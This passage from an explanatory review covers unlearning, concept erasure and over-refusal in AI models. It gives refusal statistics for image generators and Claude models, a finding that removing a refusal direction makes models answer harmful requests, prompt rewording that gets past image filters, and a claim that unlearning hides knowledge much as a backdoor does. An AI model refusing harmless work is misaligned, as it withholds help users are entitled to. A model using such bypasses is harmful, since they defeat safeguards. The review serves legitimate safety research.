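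Filters on finished pictures also blocked images of ordinary people. Stable Diffusion 3 and DALL-E 3 withheld pictures of a person with severe acne as unsafe, and two of the Stability AI models did the same for an obese person. Riccio and colleagues did not repeat the prompts with different random noise, so some results could vary between attempts. The companies may also have changed their filters since 2024.

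### Medical pictures

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of medical illustration after nudity erasure, so it is unknown whether an edited model can still draw an anatomical plate, a breast examination or a rash on the groin. The CARE score cannot show this, because a model can draw a recognisable person and still get the anatomy under the clothes wrong.

The closest evidence comes from the audit by Riccio and colleagues, which concerns filters on commercial services. Four of the five models rejected a prompt for a breastfeeding baby before generating anything. Only DALL-E 3 produced pictures of a person giving birth, and they were inaccurate. Four models also censored a person with syphilis, and four censored a person with anorexia, though depicting anorexia doesn't require nudity.

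A proper test would run the same medical prompts before and after erasure and ask clinicians to check the images. General-purpose judges would not be enough, because a detector that flags any exposed breast would count an accurate picture of a breast examination as a failure to erase nudity.

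## How far does removing knowledge spread in a language model?

Developers remove knowledge of dangerous biology from a language model so that it cannot help anyone make a weapon. Doctors, students and vaccine researchers use much of the same biology, so the model becomes less useful to them if it also loses related knowledge. Much of the evidence on this damage comes from tests of two unlearning methods, RMU and ELM, which remove knowledge in different ways.

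### RMU and ELM step by step

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) together with the WMDP questions. The method needs two collections of text, a hazardous set and a retain set. For biology, these are the research papers behind the WMDP questions and general text from Wikipedia, respectively.

Training begins with a random vector *u*, which then stays fixed. As the model reads hazardous text, training pushes its representation of every token (a word or piece of a word) at one early layer towards a long vector in the direction of *u*. As it reads the retain set, training penalises any change from the original representations. With the symbols slightly changed, the quantity to minimise is

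$$\mathbb{E}_{t \in \text{hazardous}} \lVert h_{\theta'}(t) - s\,u \rVert^2 \; + \; \alpha \, \mathbb{E}_{t \in \text{retain}} \lVert h_{\theta'}(t) - h_{\theta}(t) \rVert^2$$

where *h* is the representation of token *t* at the chosen layer, *s* sets the length of the random vector, and α sets how much the retain set counts. Only the weights of that layer and the two before it change. Later layers then receive an unusually large vector that says nothing about the text. When Li and colleagues attacked an edited model to make it explain how influenza could become more virulent, it produced little except the words "A" and "more". An earlier version of the method, CUT, steered the representations in a particular direction, that of a novice, but the team found that only the length mattered.

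Li and colleagues had also collected harmless biology papers to use as a retain set, but they left these out because RMU worked better when the retain set had little in common with the hazardous text. Similar text could teach the model the removed knowledge again. Without those papers, nothing in the formula directly protects the model's knowledge of general biology.

ELM, or Erasure of Language Memory, comes from Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*. It trains the model to write about the target as an ignorant person would. For each hazardous passage, the original model predicts the next token three times: with no introduction, after a phrase such as "As an expert in bioweapons", and after the same phrase with "novice". ELM combines the three predictions:

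$$P_{\text{new}}(x) \; \propto \; P(x) \left( \frac{P(x \mid \text{novice})}{P(x \mid \text{expert})} \right)^{\eta}$$

Suppose a technical term has a probability of 30% with no introduction, 40% after "expert" and 10% after "novice". For a vague word, the probabilities are 10%, 5% and 20%. With η = 1, the term's weight is 0.30 × 0.10/0.40 = 0.075, and the vague word's is 0.10 × 0.20/0.05 = 0.4. The term was three times as likely as the vague word, but now the vague word is about five times as likely as the term. Training adjusts the edited model to match these new probabilities.

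A second part of the objective keeps the model's predictions on a retain set unchanged. Zephyr-7B, a small open chat model, scored 56.6% on the general exam MMLU after the full ELM method, but only 23.6%, no better than guessing, when this part was left out. For smaller models, a third part trains the model to stay fluent when a user asks about the target.

RMU moves the model's representation of every token in a hazardous paper towards the same vector, including ordinary words and basic biology. ELM barely changes a prediction when a novice and an expert would write the same thing. This may make ELM more selective, though neither paper tests that explanation. ELM still doesn't cleanly separate the knowledge it removes from the knowledge it keeps. When asked how a difference between two virus families affects vaccine development, the edited model guessed "Maybe alphaviruses are alpha dominant"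 and then called the subject too dangerous to pursue.

### What the early tests showed

The term "ripple effect" comes from research on changing single facts in a model. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark of thousands of such changes. One edit gives the singer Prince a new sibling. The model should then also change its answer about the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, because Prince founded it, but not its answer about who his mother is.

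RippleEdits has six kinds of test. Four check whether the model makes changes that follow from the edit, and two check whether other facts stay unchanged. Methods that edit a model's weights had average accuracies between 38% and 66%. These averages mostly measure changes that should happen, which are the opposite of collateral damage.

The most relevant test here uses questions on other facts about the same person, such as the name of Prince's mother. After an edit to GPT-2, an early language model, accuracy on these questions was 34% to 39%, depending on the method. Cohen and colleagues counted only questions the model had answered correctly before the edit, so well over half of this knowledge was lost or inaccessible.

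The benchmark covers only facts within two logical steps of the edited fact. It does not check, for example, whether changing the capital of France alters the population of Poland. According to *ChainEdit* (2025), later research treated wanted and harmful ripple effects separately, and one group proposed that facts with similar representations are the most vulnerable to harm.

Li and colleagues gave the first clear figures on how removing dangerous biology knowledge affects neighbouring subjects. They used RMU to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security from three models. The table shows accuracy before and after removal on the WMDP biology questions, three related subjects from MMLU, and MMLU as a whole. Random guessing would give 25% accuracy.

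| Model | WMDP biology | Virology | College biology | Computer security | All of MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 52.4 → 25.9 | 68.1 → 63.2 | 65.0 → 45.0 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 50.0 → 34.3 | 82.6 → 81.3 | 80.0 → 58.0 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

Virology scores fell to the level of guessing on two of the three models, while college biology scores fell by at most five points. Scores on dangerous chemistry, which Li and colleagues tested but did not try to remove, fell by at most about three points. The damage therefore depended more on the subject than on how dangerous the knowledge was.

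Virology is only partly a neighbour, because the target includes some of it. About 18% of the WMDP biology questions concern virology with both harmful and legitimate uses. But the MMLU virology questions are introductory, and Li and colleagues wrote that RMU "unlearns too much". The training papers may be partly responsible. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025) points out that they contain a lot of harmless text, which may overlap with neighbouring knowledge.

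Even so, RMU improved on earlier methods. SCRUB, one of these, removed less of the targeted knowledge than RMU did, leaving Zephyr's WMDP biology score at 43.8%, and it did more damage to the model's college biology score, which fell to 53.5%.

The overall MMLU score hides nearly all of this damage. The Center for AI Safety's summary for general readers, *The WMDP Benchmark*, described CUT as leaving MMLU accuracy "nearly untouched", which is true of the average but not of virology. Researchers still use the average. For example, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports a single MMLU score for each edited model when it compares a new method with RMU. Yet the average and accuracy on neighbouring concepts can move in opposite directions. When *RA²* (2026) reduced its retain set from 500 examples to 100, accuracy on one set of questions near the removed material rose from 41.8%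 to 52.0%, while the overall MMLU score fell from 56.6% to 55.9%.

### RippleBench's curves

RippleBench fills in the distances between virology and the rest of MMLU. Rinberg and colleagues used it to test eight edited versions of Llama3-8B-Instruct, an open chat model. An earlier study of attacks on unlearned models had produced the edited versions, so nobody had tuned them for this benchmark. Besides RMU and ELM, the methods were:

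- GradDiff, which trains the model to predict hazardous text badly and other text well.
- TAR, which simulates attempts to restore the knowledge during training, so that real attempts are more likely to fail.
- RepNoise, which makes the representations of harmful text resemble random noise.
- RR, which redirects those representations at right angles to their old direction.
- PB&J, which removes the directions associated with the target from the representations.
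- RMU+LAT, which adds attacks on the model's internal representations to RMU's training.

The original model's accuracy was high at every distance from the target. All eight methods reduced accuracy most near the target, and with nearly all of them it recovered further away. With ELM, it recovered smoothly. GradDiff and TAR caused steep losses at every distance. RR and PB&J left accuracy on distant topics close to the original level, even late in training.

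Wikipedia articles ranked by their similarity to influenza B show what these distances mean in practice.

| Rank | Examples |
|---|---|
| Up to 10 | H3N2, the 2009 pandemic influenza virus |
| 10 to 50 | Avian influenza, viral pneumonia |
| 50 to 100 | Enteroviruses, human metapneumovirus |
| 100 to 250 | Virus-like particles, positive-strand RNA viruses |
| 250 to 500 | DNA sequencing, immunoglobulin E |
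| Beyond 500 | Berkeley DB (database software), the European Sky Shield Initiative |

A developer might accept losses among the first ten articles, since a model with no knowledge of influenza B could hardly have expert knowledge of H3N2. Losses up to rank 100 would affect answers to a medical student's questions about common respiratory infections. Losses up to rank 500 would also affect standard laboratory techniques and the biology of allergies. Losses beyond that, such as those from GradDiff and TAR, affect subjects with no evident connection to disease.

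Some of the damage that appears far from one target is close to another. This can't explain most of the difference between methods, because all eight were tested on the same questions and RR and PB&J did well on the distant ones.

Gentler curves may also reflect weaker removal. GradDiff and TAR, which suppressed the target most strongly, also did the most damage to distant concepts. A fair comparison would first adjust every method to remove the same amount of the target.

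### Does a method leave the same curve on every model?

Rinberg and colleagues also tested ELM on Mistral-7B, Zephyr-7B and a compressed version of Yi-34B. The curves were nearly identical to the one on Llama3, with similar loss near the target and a similar rate of recovery. They conclude that the curve depends on the unlearning method, not the model. If so, a developer could test a method on a small model and expect similar damage on a larger one.

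The evidence for ELM is good, and its own paper supports it. Gandikota and colleagues used ELM on five models of various sizes for which they report MMLU scores before and after, and the loss was between about two and five points. (Rohit Gandikota is an author of both papers.)

RMU was less consistent. In the ELM paper's tests, it lowered MMLU scores by one point on Zephyr, seven on Llama3-8B-Instruct and 22 on Llama3-8B without chat training. It also removed less of the target knowledge from the Llama models, leaving WMDP biology accuracy at 46% and 49%, compared with about 31% on Zephyr. Gandikota and colleagues were comparing RMU with their own method, ELM, so better settings for RMU might have narrowed the gap. But Li and colleagues, who invented RMU, also found that its effects varied by model, with virology scores falling 35 points on Yi and 16 on Mixtral.

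Rinberg and colleagues report that RMU's curves also matched across models, but in describing the experiment they name only Llama3 and Zephyr for RMU, and they ran the other six methods only on Llama3. Their conclusion is therefore well supported for ELM and plausible for other methods, provided the settings suit the model.

The damage also depends on how long the model is trained. Each method came with eight checkpoints, copies of the model saved at successive stages of unlearning. RMU's accuracy fell steadily from one checkpoint to the next. ELM's dropped sharply at first and then partly recovered, and GradDiff's also fell early and improved later. A developer who stops ELM as soon as the target knowledge is gone may therefore release a model with more damage than necessary.

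### Why were the exact test questions hit hardest?

The edited models did much worse on the original WMDP questions than on RippleBench questions about the nearest articles, or even the same topics. Rinberg and colleagues call this the "bomb-next-door" gap. They think unlearning mostly suppresses particular phrasings and affects the underlying concepts less. Words with two meanings, such as "mole", may also add some misleading neighbours.

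If they are right, a low WMDP score is misleading, because a user could recover the knowledge by rewording a question. But this explanation is hard to reconcile with how the methods were trained. Li and colleagues trained RMU only on research papers, not on the WMDP questions, and ELM's biology training text came from the same collection, so neither method had the questions' exact wording to suppress.

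Li and colleagues removed 122 biology questions from WMDP because they were too sensitive to publish. Zephyr's accuracy on these was similar to its accuracy on WMDP, both before and after RMU. This suggests that unlearning affected more than the published wording, since otherwise the model should have kept answering the unpublished questions. The fall in accuracy on introductory virology questions from a different exam also shows that RMU's effect extends beyond the WMDP items.

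A simpler explanation is that the two sets of questions test different kinds of knowledge. Specialists wrote the WMDP questions, many of which test laboratory detail, such as which mutation often arises when poliovirus adapts to growth in cultured cells. A language model wrote RippleBench's questions from the main facts in Wikipedia articles. An edited model could lose the laboratory detail and still answer encyclopaedia-level questions about polio. Many of RippleBench's questions may also need little specialist knowledge, since crowdworkers got nearly half of an easy selection right without seeing the facts.

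Guessing could widen the gap further. RippleBench's correct answers are unevenly spread across the answer letters, so a model that always picks the same letter can score above chance. Some of the accuracy that seems to remain on neighbouring concepts may therefore come from guessing rather than knowledge.

Rinberg and colleagues argue that their human checks rule out a flaw in the benchmark, but the checks did not compare the difficulty of RippleBench's questions with that of WMDP's. A direct test would be to reword the WMDP questions without changing the facts they test. If accuracy recovered, the wording would explain the drop. If it stayed low while the model could still answer encyclopaedic questions on the same topics, the cause would be the kind of question. For RMU at least, the 122 unpublished questions make the second outcome more likely.

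### Celebrities, invented authors and novels

Outside biology, the clearest evidence that damage also shrinks with distance from the target comes from Wikipedia passages. Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, found that unlearning reduced quiz accuracy by 9.3 points on the removed passages, 3.6 on others in the same subject area and 2.9 on other subjects. Damage therefore fell sharply between the removed passages and others in the same subject area, but was only 0.7 points lower on other subjects. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) likewise found that a model's answers changed most on the retained examples whose representations were closest to those of the removed ones.

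The usual test for real people is RWKU, in which a model is made to forget 100 famous people. *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) describes the test's neighbours as knowledge closely related to the person but outside what the model should forget. RWKU also measures general ability, so it covers the target, its neighbours and everything else. That can reveal collateral damage, but three points are too few to show in detail how damage changes with distance from the target. Published results may also understate the damage. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) generally chose each method's settings for the best balance between forgetting the target and keeping its neighbours, and a developer who tuned only for forgetting would probably do more harm.

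TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors, compares facts to forget with facts to keep, without ordering them by distance. Research on people and authors also suggests that damage does not depend only on meaning. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025) distinguishes neighbours directly linked to the target, neighbours that share its background, and questions with a similar sentence structure. For the Renaissance historian Benedetto Varchi, the neighbours by background include Petrarch and Leonardo Bruni. The paper reports earlier evidence that questions with a similar structure suffered most. After a model unlearns where one author was born, it might do worse on any question that begins "Where was". RippleBench cannot detect this because it orders questions only by subject.

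Tests on novels show even less about how far the damage spreads. When Gandikota and colleagues used ELM to remove Harry Potter from Llama-2-7B, accuracy fell from 66.4% to 38.3% on questions about the books and from 47.0% to 45.3% on MMLU. They did not test other fantasy novels, where the damage would probably have been greatest. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) used another method, NPO, to unlearn a set of stories. The model stopped copying them word for word, but the characters and fictional worlds it wrote remained similar to the originals. The stories were therefore not fully removed, and the result does not show how unlearning them affected other books by the same writers.

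### How the pattern compares with image models

As in image models, removing knowledge from a language model usually does the most damage near the target, and how far the damage spreads depends strongly on the method. With GradDiff and TAR it spreads widely, as it did with Forget-Me-Not, which damaged pictures of dissimilar objects as well as close relatives of the target.

However, the targets differ greatly in size. Most of the image experiments erased one breed, object or artist, whereas the unlearning methods tried to remove a field with hundreds of topics. Erasing 100 artists together is a closer comparison, and in that test one version of ESD damaged the styles of the artists it was meant to keep as much as those it erased. The broad losses from GradDiff and TAR are therefore weak evidence that knowledge is more entangled in language models than in image models.

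ELM's curve also varied less between models than the damage from ESD, which harmed the neighbours of "dog" far more on FLUX than on Stable Diffusion 1.4. ELM's results may have been more consistent because the four language models have similar designs, while the two image models do not.

Similarity in meaning only partly predicts which concepts will be damaged in image and language models. Erasing one person named John from an image model can spoil its pictures of another John, and similar sentence structure may also spread damage in language models. Damage in image models is also asymmetric, meaning that erasing one concept can harm another more than the reverse. RippleBench can't show whether the same is true of knowledge, because the edited models lost all the dangerous topics together. Researchers would have to unlearn influenza and anthrax separately to find out which removal does more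 harm to the other topic's neighbours.

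## Do models trained to refuse a subject also refuse harmless requests near it?

When developers train a chat model to refuse a larger share of harmful requests, it may also refuse many harmless ones that resemble them. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) illustrates this common side effect with the question of how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a Python program. The model should answer that question, although it should refuse to explain how to kill a person.

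Refusal training is not meant to remove knowledge, so the model still has the information needed to explain how to stop a Python process, but it may now refuse to do so.

A commercial system can also turn down a request without the model refusing it. Many developers use a classifier, a separate and usually smaller model, to check requests and outputs and block some of them. The user may not notice whether the model or the classifier turned down a harmless request, but the developer has to fix whichever one did.

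### Requests that only sound harmful

Researchers test for over-refusal with harmless prompts that share words or subject matter with forbidden ones. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) traces the history of these tests. The first for language models was XSTest in 2023, which had 250 handwritten prompts in ten categories. OR-Bench followed in 2024 with about 80,000 prompts written by language models.

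*Safety for Whom?* (2026) lists 18 types of reasons a prompt can sound dangerous, including words with two meanings, violent figures of speech, crimes in fiction, historical discussion and professional work. Studies usually use another model to decide whether an answer counts as a refusal. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026), for example, uses GPT-5.1.

Prompts that test for over-refusal can become too easy. One older set includes a question about why unicorns may not attend public schools, which resembles a request for discriminatory content. Cheng and colleagues found that advanced image generators rarely refused prompts of this kind. A low over-refusal rate can therefore mean that the model is good at telling harmless requests from harmful ones, or that the test is out of date.

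### Refusals by recent models

The refusal rates published in 2026 for harmless requests range from zero to almost half. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tested audio-input models on harmless requests that sound harmful. Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8% of them and MiMo-V2-Omni 45.4%.

Anthropic reports far lower rates for its Claude models. Its test uses harmless requests on sensitive subjects, covering 16 policy areas in seven languages, and a matching set of harmful requests. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives results for each model alone and with the system prompt, the standing instructions Anthropic adds on its chat website. None of these results includes the separate classifiers.

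| Model | Harmless requests refused: alone | Harmless requests refused: with instructions | Harmful requests handled safely: alone | Harmful requests handled safely: with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% | 96.67% | 99.20% |
| Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% | 96.94% | 99.54% |

The instructions made every model safer but also made it refuse more harmless requests. For Fable 5.1, safe handling rose by almost five percentage points and over-refusal by a third of a point. Anthropic produced both changes without altering the model's weights. Instructions had less consistent effects in AOR-Bench, where telling models to scrutinise requests, rather than to be helpful, made some refuse more, had little effect on others, and reduced refusals in some categories.

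A model that refuses more harmless requests is not necessarily safer. Sonnet 5 refused more of them than Fable 5, both with and without instructions, yet it handled slightly fewer harmful requests safely. Fable 5 was evidently better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

The trade-off is clearer in computer security, where defenders and attackers use many of the same techniques. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious security requests in its coding tool much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones. Opus 5.5 went the other way. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, it helped with harmless and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, and it refused malicious requests least often. (A dual-use task is one with both legitimate and harmful applications.)

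### What causes a false refusal?

The training examples are part of the cause. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue that a model learns to associate refusal with cues in harmful training requests, including cues that are harmless in themselves. If many of those requests begin "How do I kill", the model may also learn to refuse harmless questions that begin that way. Their training method, which takes these cues into account, struck a better balance than earlier methods between resisting attempts to get around refusals and answering harmless requests.

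The wording of the refusals used in training also affects over-refusal. These refusals typically begin with a stock apology and then give a reason. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that the apology makes models rely more on superficial cues and less on what the request means. In its example, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on both the apology and the reason refused a harmful request and a harmless one that resembled it. A version trained on the reasons alone refused only the harmful request. Removing the apology from training answers may therefore prevent some over-refusal without new prompts.

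*Safety for Whom?* takes the more direct approach of adding harmless requests that resemble harmful ones to the training data. It uses a safety classifier to discard any that are actually harmful, then discards those that the model being trained did not answer properly. The second check keeps refusals out of the training data, but it may also exclude the harmless requests that the model most needs to learn to answer.

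According to *Minionese* (2026), Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a single direction in a model's internal representations controlled refusal. The model refused harmless requests when they added this direction, and it stopped refusing harmful ones when they removed it. The ability to answer had therefore survived the refusal training.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) reports that different kinds of refusal correspond to distinct directions in a model's activations. Strengthening or weakening any of these directions produced nearly the same trade-off between correctly refusing harmful requests and wrongly refusing harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused, not whether it did. This suggests that correct and false refusals largely share a mechanism, so weakening it reduces both.

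A model may judge whether a request is harmful separately from deciding whether to refuse it. *Minionese* describes a 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues that found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal in a model's activations. A false refusal could then occur because the model mistakes a harmless request for a harmful one, or because it represents the request as harmless and refuses anyway. Better training examples might correct the first error, but correcting the second would require changing how the model's judgement of harm affects its response.

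### Image generators and their filters

OVERT extends over-refusal testing to image generators. It has 4,600 harmless prompts in nine categories: individuals' privacy, information about organisations, copyright, discrimination, self-harm, sexual content, illegal activities, unethical or unsafe actions, and violence. Another 1,785 prompts are harmful versions of some of the harmless ones.

Cheng and colleagues used the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash to write the prompts and screen them for harm. People checked 100 prompts per category and found that more than 92% of those Gemini had passed as harmless were harmless. The researchers then kept prompts that another model, Chameleon-7B, often refused, so the results describe difficult cases, not everyday requests.

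The study tested five systems on the harmful prompts and on 1,800 of the harmless ones. A system counted as refusing if it returned no picture or a blacked-out one. An outcome counted as safe if the system refused or if at least two of three vision models judged the picture harmless.

| System | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused | Harmful prompts with a safe outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
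| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0% | 3.0% | 19.5% |
| DALL-E 3, through its programming interface | 18.5% | 57.2% | 67.4% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 48.6% | 57.5% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro, strictest setting | 35.9% | 54.6% | 62.2% |
| DALL-E 3, through ChatGPT | 51.7% | 76.3% | 82.5% |

Cheng and colleagues report that models that refuse more harmless prompts also tend to produce more safe outcomes on harmful ones. The rank correlation is 0.898, where 1 would mean that the two rankings match exactly. It falls to 0.7 when calculated from the five overall averages in their table. DALL-E 3's API refused about half as many harmless prompts as FLUX and still had more safe outcomes on harmful prompts, so a developer can improve on the usual trade-off.

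Most of these refusals probably came from filters around the image model, not from the model. FLUX's filter, which checks finished pictures for violent, sexual and similar content, blocked 86.5% of the harmless prompts about violence but only 3% of those about copyright. OVERT excluded methods that edit a model's weights, so it does not compare filtering with concept erasure.

Some refusals seem to depend more on words than on meaning. In an audit by Riccio and colleagues, every prompt containing "nude" failed. DALL-E 3, used through ChatGPT, refused 74% of the harmless prompts about illegal activities and 67% of the harmful ones. FLUX also refused more of the harmless prompts (72.5%) than of the harmful ones (58.4%). In one pair of prompts, a request for a video game scene about planning heroin smuggling routes was refused, but a request for a realistic picture of smugglers planning their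 routes was not.

Rewording a prompt can get it past a filter, but often changes its meaning. When Gemini rewrote the harmless prompts about illegal activities, the refusal rate of DALL-E 3 through ChatGPT fell from 74% to 3%, but only 44% of the rewritten prompts kept their original meaning.

### Biology and security behind a classifier

Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, shows that a classifier can block requests even when the model itself rarely refuses. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to vetted partners. On its own, Mythos 5 refused 0.03% of harmless requests in Anthropic's general test. Fable 5 adds classifiers for subjects including biology and security. When one is triggered, a less capable Claude model answers instead, so the user gets a weaker answer rather than a refusal.

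According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because it could not yet separate harmless from dangerous research precisely enough. The two can be very close. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom.

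An average over all users hides most of the refusals concentrated in particular subjects. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) said at launch that the safeguards were triggered in less than 5% of sessions. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI, an independent tester, found a refusal rate of nearly 100% on biology and security questions. Both figures can be right because most sessions concern neither subject.

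In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to allow more harmless uses and retrained it. Biology requests sent to the weaker model fell by about 85%. Fable 5 could now help people interpret laboratory results, understand symptoms and study biology, but virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model. Anthropic also chose to keep a safety margin by blocking some requests that are very likely harmless. A more accurate classifier would not remove those blocks unless Anthropic also narrowed the margin.

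Fable 5.1 also changed which security work is allowed. Users can look for flaws in source code but not in compiled programs, the machine-readable form in which companies usually distribute software. Defenders are more likely than attackers to have the source code, although some people have innocent reasons to examine a compiled program. Fable 5.1 blocked far less of the purely defensive coding work than Fable 5 did, but more than Opus 5 did.

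Blocks fell again in the next version, Fable 5.2, which had about 55% fewer than Fable 5.1 in early testing, with a fall of about 60% in security and 40% in biology, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. These figures count all blocks, not only mistaken ones. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, most of the reduction would have come from harmless requests.

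### Is this the same damage as erasure causes?

Over-refusal and damage from erasure both mainly affect concepts close to the target, tend to increase as developers suppress the target more strongly, and can spread through shared words as well as shared meaning. For example, a false refusal of the Python question resembles the difficulty of keeping Bill Murray after erasing Bill Clinton.

The unlearning method RMU reduced two models' scores on introductory virology to the level of guessing. Fable 5's classifier also cut most users off from the model's knowledge of virology, but left that knowledge in the weights. Anthropic restored access to much of biology within two months by retraining the classifier, and vetted researchers can apply for versions with looser safeguards. After RMU, a developer would have to restore the model's knowledge of virology through further training or go back to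 the original weights.

Refusals are also easier to notice than the errors that unlearning can cause. A user who gets a refusal knows that something is missing and can rephrase the question or look elsewhere. A model that has unlearned one virus may instead give a confident wrong answer about a related one, and the user may have no way of telling that it is wrong.

Loosening a model's refusals so that it answers harmless requests near the subject may also let more harmful requests through. Users outside the company generally cannot change what the model refuses, so for a virologist without special access, refused knowledge is as unavailable as if the model had lost it.

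## Why are neighbours damaged, and can the damage be predicted?

Similar concepts share parts of their representations inside a model, so a change to one also changes the others. This sharing, which researchers call entanglement, would explain why collateral damage is usually worst for concepts close to the target.

### Removing a direction

Suppose that a model represents the target by a vector *t* and a neighbour by a vector *n*. The simplest way to erase the target is to remove the direction of *t* from every vector. The neighbour then becomes

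$$n' = n - \frac{\langle t, n \rangle}{\langle t, t \rangle}\, t$$

where ⟨*t*, *n*⟩ is the dot product, the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries. AdaVD, one of the methods in the Snoopy test, starts from this operation and applies it to the values in an image generator's cross-attention layers.

The operation splits *n* into a part along *t* and a part at right angles to *t*, and discards the part along *t*. If cos θ is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, the discarded part has length ‖*n*‖ cos θ. Pythagoras's theorem gives the squared length of what remains:

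$$\lVert n' \rVert^2 = \lVert n \rVert^2 \, (1 - \cos^2 \theta)$$

A neighbour with a similarity of 0.8 to the target loses 64% of its squared length, while a concept with a similarity of 0.2 loses 4%. The second concept is a quarter as similar but loses a sixteenth as much, so the damage falls faster than the similarity.

An example with three axes shows which part of the neighbour disappears. Let the first axis stand for features that all spaniels share, the second for features peculiar to the springer, and the third for features peculiar to the Clumber. The springer, the target, is (0.8, 0.6, 0) and the Clumber is (0.8, 0, 0.6). Both vectors have length 1, and their similarity is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Removing the springer's direction from the Clumber gives

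$$(0.8,\; 0,\; 0.6) - 0.64 \times (0.8,\; 0.6,\; 0) = (0.288,\; -0.384,\; 0.6)$$

The length of the Clumber's vector falls from 1 to 0.77. Its distinctive features stay at 0.6, but the features it shares with other spaniels fall from 0.8 to 0.29. Its value for the springer's distinctive features goes from zero to negative.

Upman and colleagues argue that much of the collateral damage from this kind of erasure arises because the direction for a character, painter or celebrity also carries features that others of the same kind share. Removing only the second axis in the example would leave the Clumber untouched. But the springer would keep its shared features, so the model might still draw some kind of spaniel when asked for a springer.

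The same geometry may explain why erasing many concepts is riskier than erasing one. If the targets' directions are at right angles to one another, the losses in the neighbour's squared length add up. A neighbour with a similarity of 0.1 to each of 50 such targets loses 1% of its squared length per target, or half in total.

### Where real models differ

The damage to a picture depends on more than how much the vector shortens. According to earlier work cited in *Precise, Fast, and Low-cost Concept Erasure in Value Space*, a vector's direction matters more to the meaning of an image than its length. In the spaniel example, the Clumber's vector turns by about 40 degrees, which may do more harm than the loss of length. The vector also passes through many more layers, which can weaken or amplify the change.

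In the AdaVD paper's tests, plain projection also removed too much from other concepts. AdaVD therefore scales the removal for each token by an S-shaped function of the token's similarity to the target, so weakly related tokens lose even less than they would under the squared-similarity rule.

Many edits don't delete a direction at all. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* describes a family of methods that change a weight matrix *W* so that the target produces the output of a replacement concept, *r*. The smallest change to *W* that achieves this alters the neighbour's output by

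$$\frac{\langle t, n \rangle}{\langle t, t \rangle}\,(W r - W t)$$

The bracket is the change that turns the target into its replacement, and the fraction is the share of that change the neighbour receives. A Clumber spaniel with an overlap of 0.64 receives 64% of the change intended for the springer. The change is small when the replacement resembles the target, but it may be large when the replacement is an empty prompt. Practical methods usually add a retain set, which alters the solution, but concepts outside that set can still receive part of the change.

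The geometric picture may fit unlearning in language models least well. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined public models that had unlearned hazardous computer-security knowledge and found that most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. They compare the mechanism to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that particular inputs set off. If that comparison is right, a neighbouring concept could trigger the mechanism by mistake, and the model would then handle the concept badly even though its representation was undamaged. That would resemble over-refusal more than the loss of a shared direction.

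### How training on one example changes another

Most weight-editing methods train the model in many small steps instead of solving an equation, but overlap matters here too. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, work through the simplest case, a linear model that must forget one example. Gradient ascent, a basic unlearning method, adjusts the weights at each step to make the model's error on that example larger. If *x<sub>f</sub>* is the example to forget, *x<sub>q</sub>* is any other example, and *e<sub>f</sub>* and *e<sub>q</sub>* are the model's errors on them, one step of size η has these effects:

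$$e_f \;\to\; (1 + 2\eta \lVert x_f \rVert^2)\, e_f \qquad\qquad e_q \;\to\; e_q + 2\eta \langle x_q, x_f \rangle\, e_f$$

The other example changes only through its overlap with the forgotten one. Suppose both vectors have length 1, the step size is 0.05 and the initial error on the forgotten example is 1. That error grows by 10% a step and reaches 2.59 after ten steps, a rise of 1.59. An example with an overlap of 0.64 shifts by 0.64 × 1.59, or about 1.02, and one with an overlap of 0.1 shifts by about 0.16.

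The shift can increase an example's existing error or partly cancel it, so on average the harm depends on the square of the shift. Dolgova and Stich prove that the extra squared error is proportional to the squared overlap, apart from a small term that shrinks as the training set grows. They measure this extra error against a model retrained from scratch without the forgotten example. The retrained model is a fair reference because even perfect deletion can make a model slightly worse at similar examples.

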